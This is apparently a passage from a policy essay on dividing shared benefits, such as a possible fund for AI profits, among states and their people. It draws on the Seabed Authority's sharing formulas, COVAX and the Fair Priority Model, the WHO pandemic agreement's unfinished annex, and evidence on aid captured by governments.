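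Equal shares per state make more sense for costs that hardly depend on population. Suppose a state of any size needs about $5 million to set up an office that can test AI systems. Under equal shares per person, the smallest state would get $1 million and could not afford one. The last rule covers this cost first and then treats people equally. Money for the offices could go to states in equal amounts even if only people have claims, since the people of a small state need such an office as much as anyone else.

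### The seabed formula

The International Seabed Authority has spent years on a similar problem. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the minerals of the international seabed the common heritage of humankind, so the Authority has to share out what mining companies pay for them. The Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and Other Economic Benefits from Deep-Sea Mining* (2022) explains that the convention supports two reasons for sharing. Joint ownership suggests equal shares for everyone, while the convention's concern for developing countries suggests giving more to the poor.

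The original formula multiplies each state's share of population by an income weight, the average national income per head divided by the state's own. A state with half the average income therefore has a weight of 2. Another version, called the geometric mean, takes the square root of the result:

share = √(population share × income weight) ÷ the sum of the same quantity for all states

Taking the square root narrows the differences between states. With the same weight of 3 for the middle state, the geometric mean gives the three states above about $6.4 million, $33.1 million and $60.5 million. That is $6.38 per person in the smallest state and 67 cents in the largest, although neither state is poor. The result lies between equal shares per state and shares based on population. The square root also weakens the preference for poor states, since it reduces a weight of 3 to about 1.7.

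With real countries the effect is larger. India would get 27.72% of the money under the original formula but 7.23% under the geometric mean. Tuvalu, a Pacific state of about 11,000 people, would get 0.0125% under the geometric mean. If the Authority distributed $100 million using the geometric mean, Tuvalu would get $12,500, or a little over a dollar per person, while India would get about half a cent per person, even though income per person in Tuvalu is nearly three times India's.

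The Authority's researchers nevertheless concluded that the geometric mean produces the least inequality. They compared the shares that states receive, so a formula did better if it brought India's payment closer to Tuvalu's. If they had compared payments per person, the same change would have counted as an increase in inequality. By measuring inequality between states, they partly decided whose claims count before testing the formulas.

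In July 2023 the Authority's Finance Committee called the geometric mean a useful starting point for discussion. In *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund*, the consultant Cooper divides a hypothetical $250 million among member states and reports $40.8 million for India and $28,788 for Fiji. He attributes these figures to the geometric mean, but they match the original formula with a minimum and maximum share. The geometric mean would give India about $18 million and Fiji about $270,000. Cooper cites the tiny payments to small states as a drawback of paying governments directly, but the size of those payments depends heavily on the formula.

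There may not be much to divide at first. The estimates that Cooper cites put the Authority's revenue from one mine at about $90 million to $105 million a year, though one proposed site could bring in well over twice that. The Authority must first pay its running costs, about $15 million a year under the budget its Finance Committee recommended for 2027 and 2028, and must also compensate developing countries whose own mines lose business. If compensation took a quarter of $100 million in revenue, about $60 million would remain after both deductions, which is $350,000 per member state or less than a cent per person. Bombaka and Tippet, in *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, similarly conclude that developing countries would get virtually nothing and a few companies nearly everything. Greenpeace, which campaigns against deep-sea mining, commissioned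 their study, but the Authority's own figures support a similar conclusion.

By July 2026 the International Seabed Authority still had no agreed formula. Its *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026) shows that members were discussing whether a proposed Common Heritage Fund should distribute money directly or indirectly. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026), countries including Jamaica, Costa Rica, Brazil and Argentina wanted to keep alternatives to the fund open.

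The Authority's annual session ended soon afterwards without agreement on mining rules, and blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026) reports that more than 45 countries now favour a moratorium. *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) reports that the United States, which never joined the Authority, has begun to license mining outside it. The formula would be little use if mining companies paid the US government instead. An international fund for AI profits could face the same problem, since the countries that host the leading developers could stay out of it.

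### Vaccines by population or by need

COVAX, the international programme that supplied COVID-19 vaccines, had too few doses at first. It planned to give participating countries doses in proportion to population until each had enough for 20% of its people, and only then to consider which countries faced the greatest threat. Countries could accept this rule without arguing over whose need was greater.

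In 2020, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues proposed an alternative, the Fair Priority Model. They argued that treating countries identically is unfair when the disease is doing far more harm in some than in others. Doses would go first to countries where they would prevent the most years of life lost to early death, then to those where they would also do the most to reduce poverty and economic damage, and finally to those where the virus was spreading fastest.

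Suppose two countries have 10 million people each, and there are 2 million doses. A million doses would save 10,000 years of life in the first country and 2,000 in the second. COVAX's rule gives each country a million doses, which saves 12,000 years. If a second million doses would save as many years in the first country as the first million, the Fair Priority Model gives that country all 2 million, which saves 20,000 years. Under both rules, the doses go to governments and each country's share depends on its people, but COVAX allocates by population and the Fair Priority Model by years of life saved.

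The Fair Priority Model seems better in principle, but it requires reliable forecasts of deaths while an epidemic changes every week. A government that expected to wait under the model would also have more reason to buy its own doses, and rich countries did so on a large scale even under COVAX's simpler rule. Neither rule is in use now, because COVAX closed at the end of 2023.

### The unfinished pandemic agreement

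On 20 May 2025, member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement to try to settle such matters before the next emergency. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO, at least half of that as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. WHO would distribute these supplies by health risk and need.

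Negotiators have not finished the annex that has to turn these promises into working rules, and in May 2026 they gave themselves another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes competing plans from a group of African countries and the European Union. Both plans include binding contracts, but they differ on where to keep the samples and data and on when users would start to owe something in return. Another dispute is whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms, which would leave WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer later.

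Developing countries fear that they will hand over their data with no guarantee of getting anything in return. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, rich countries want users to be able to download genetic sequences anonymously, which would make it impossible to know who owes what. The Cali Fund avoids tracing individual downloads, but it depends on voluntary payments. A binding contract would be stronger, but the negotiators would have to agree on one.

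*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that the September round moved the two sides closer but ended without consensus. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex by May* (2026) reports that, after the November round, governments again promised to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027. Countries are waiting for the annex before they sign and ratify the agreement, so its 20% target does not yet bind any manufacturer.

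States can also negotiate as a group, as they did in the talks in December 2025, when more than 80 countries put forward draft contracts together. A patient whose blood sample helps a company design a vaccine could never negotiate that way.

### Money that governments keep

A government that receives money for its people may not spend it on them. The Authority's technical study gives this as a reason to fund projects instead of paying cash. The objection to letting a dictator sell a country's oil also applies to paying him its share, since controlling the capital city does not give him the right to act for its people.

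Foreign aid provides some evidence of how much money goes missing when it is given to states. Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers (2022), in *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid*, examined 22 countries that depend heavily on aid from the World Bank. In the quarters when aid arrived, deposits from these countries in offshore financial centres rose by about 7.5% of the aid's value on average. The data did not show who owned the accounts, and they would not have included money that officials spent at home.

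Bypassing the government also costs money. Suppose the fund in the earlier example sends its $22.9 million to the government of the poor middle state, and 7.5%, or about $1.7 million, disappears. Paying each of the 9 million people directly, at 30 cents per transfer, would cost $2.7 million. But if the payments were $100 per person, each transfer would still cost 30 cents, while sending the money through the government would lose $7.50 per person. Paying people directly therefore makes sense for large sums but not for very small ones, unless the government is far more corrupt than in this example.

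Legitimacy also matters, though it is harder to measure. Citizens can vote out an elected minister who wastes a grant, but they have no vote over a foreign foundation. A donor that runs its own clinics may also hire nurses away from public hospitals and leave the health ministry with less control over its own plans. These are good reasons to work through an elected government even when it is somewhat wasteful, but weak reasons to pay a regime that allows no opposition or excludes a minority from its services.

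### Conditions on the money

A donor can attach conditions to the money instead of bypassing the government. The Seabed Authority's Finance Committee discussed this in July 2026 and suggested that any conditions should support aims such as sustainable development and training. Under Cooper's proposal, a formula would set the maximum each state could receive, and states would get money only for approved projects. The fund would offer up to $15,000 towards preparing an application. That is more than half of the $28,788 that Cooper's table assigns to Fiji, so a small state might spend much of its effort applying. Cooper notes that critics fault some international funds for high costs, slow payment and complicated rules that shut out the poorest countries.

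Conditions can also serve the donor instead of the recipient's people, such as a requirement that the government buy only the donor's cloud services or vote with the donor at the United Nations. Requiring the government to publish what it received, or to serve every region, protects the people whose claims justify the payment. A reasonable test is whether the recipient's citizens would want the condition if they knew about it. Donors could apply this test more honestly if recipient governments and local organisations helped write the conditions, as long as the governments could not veto all scrutiny of themselves.

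Cash can often go to individuals with the government's cooperation. The government could supply a list of residents, the donor could pay them through their phones, and both could publish the totals so that people could check what they should have received. However, a government could still leave its opponents off the list.

If a government refuses to cooperate or uses the goods against its own people, a donor can still give some things directly to people. They can download an open-weight model, and a charity can pay for hosted access as long as the government does not block the internet. But a donor cannot build a national power grid without the government's cooperation, so people under the worst governments may receive phones and subscriptions and still have no reliable electricity.
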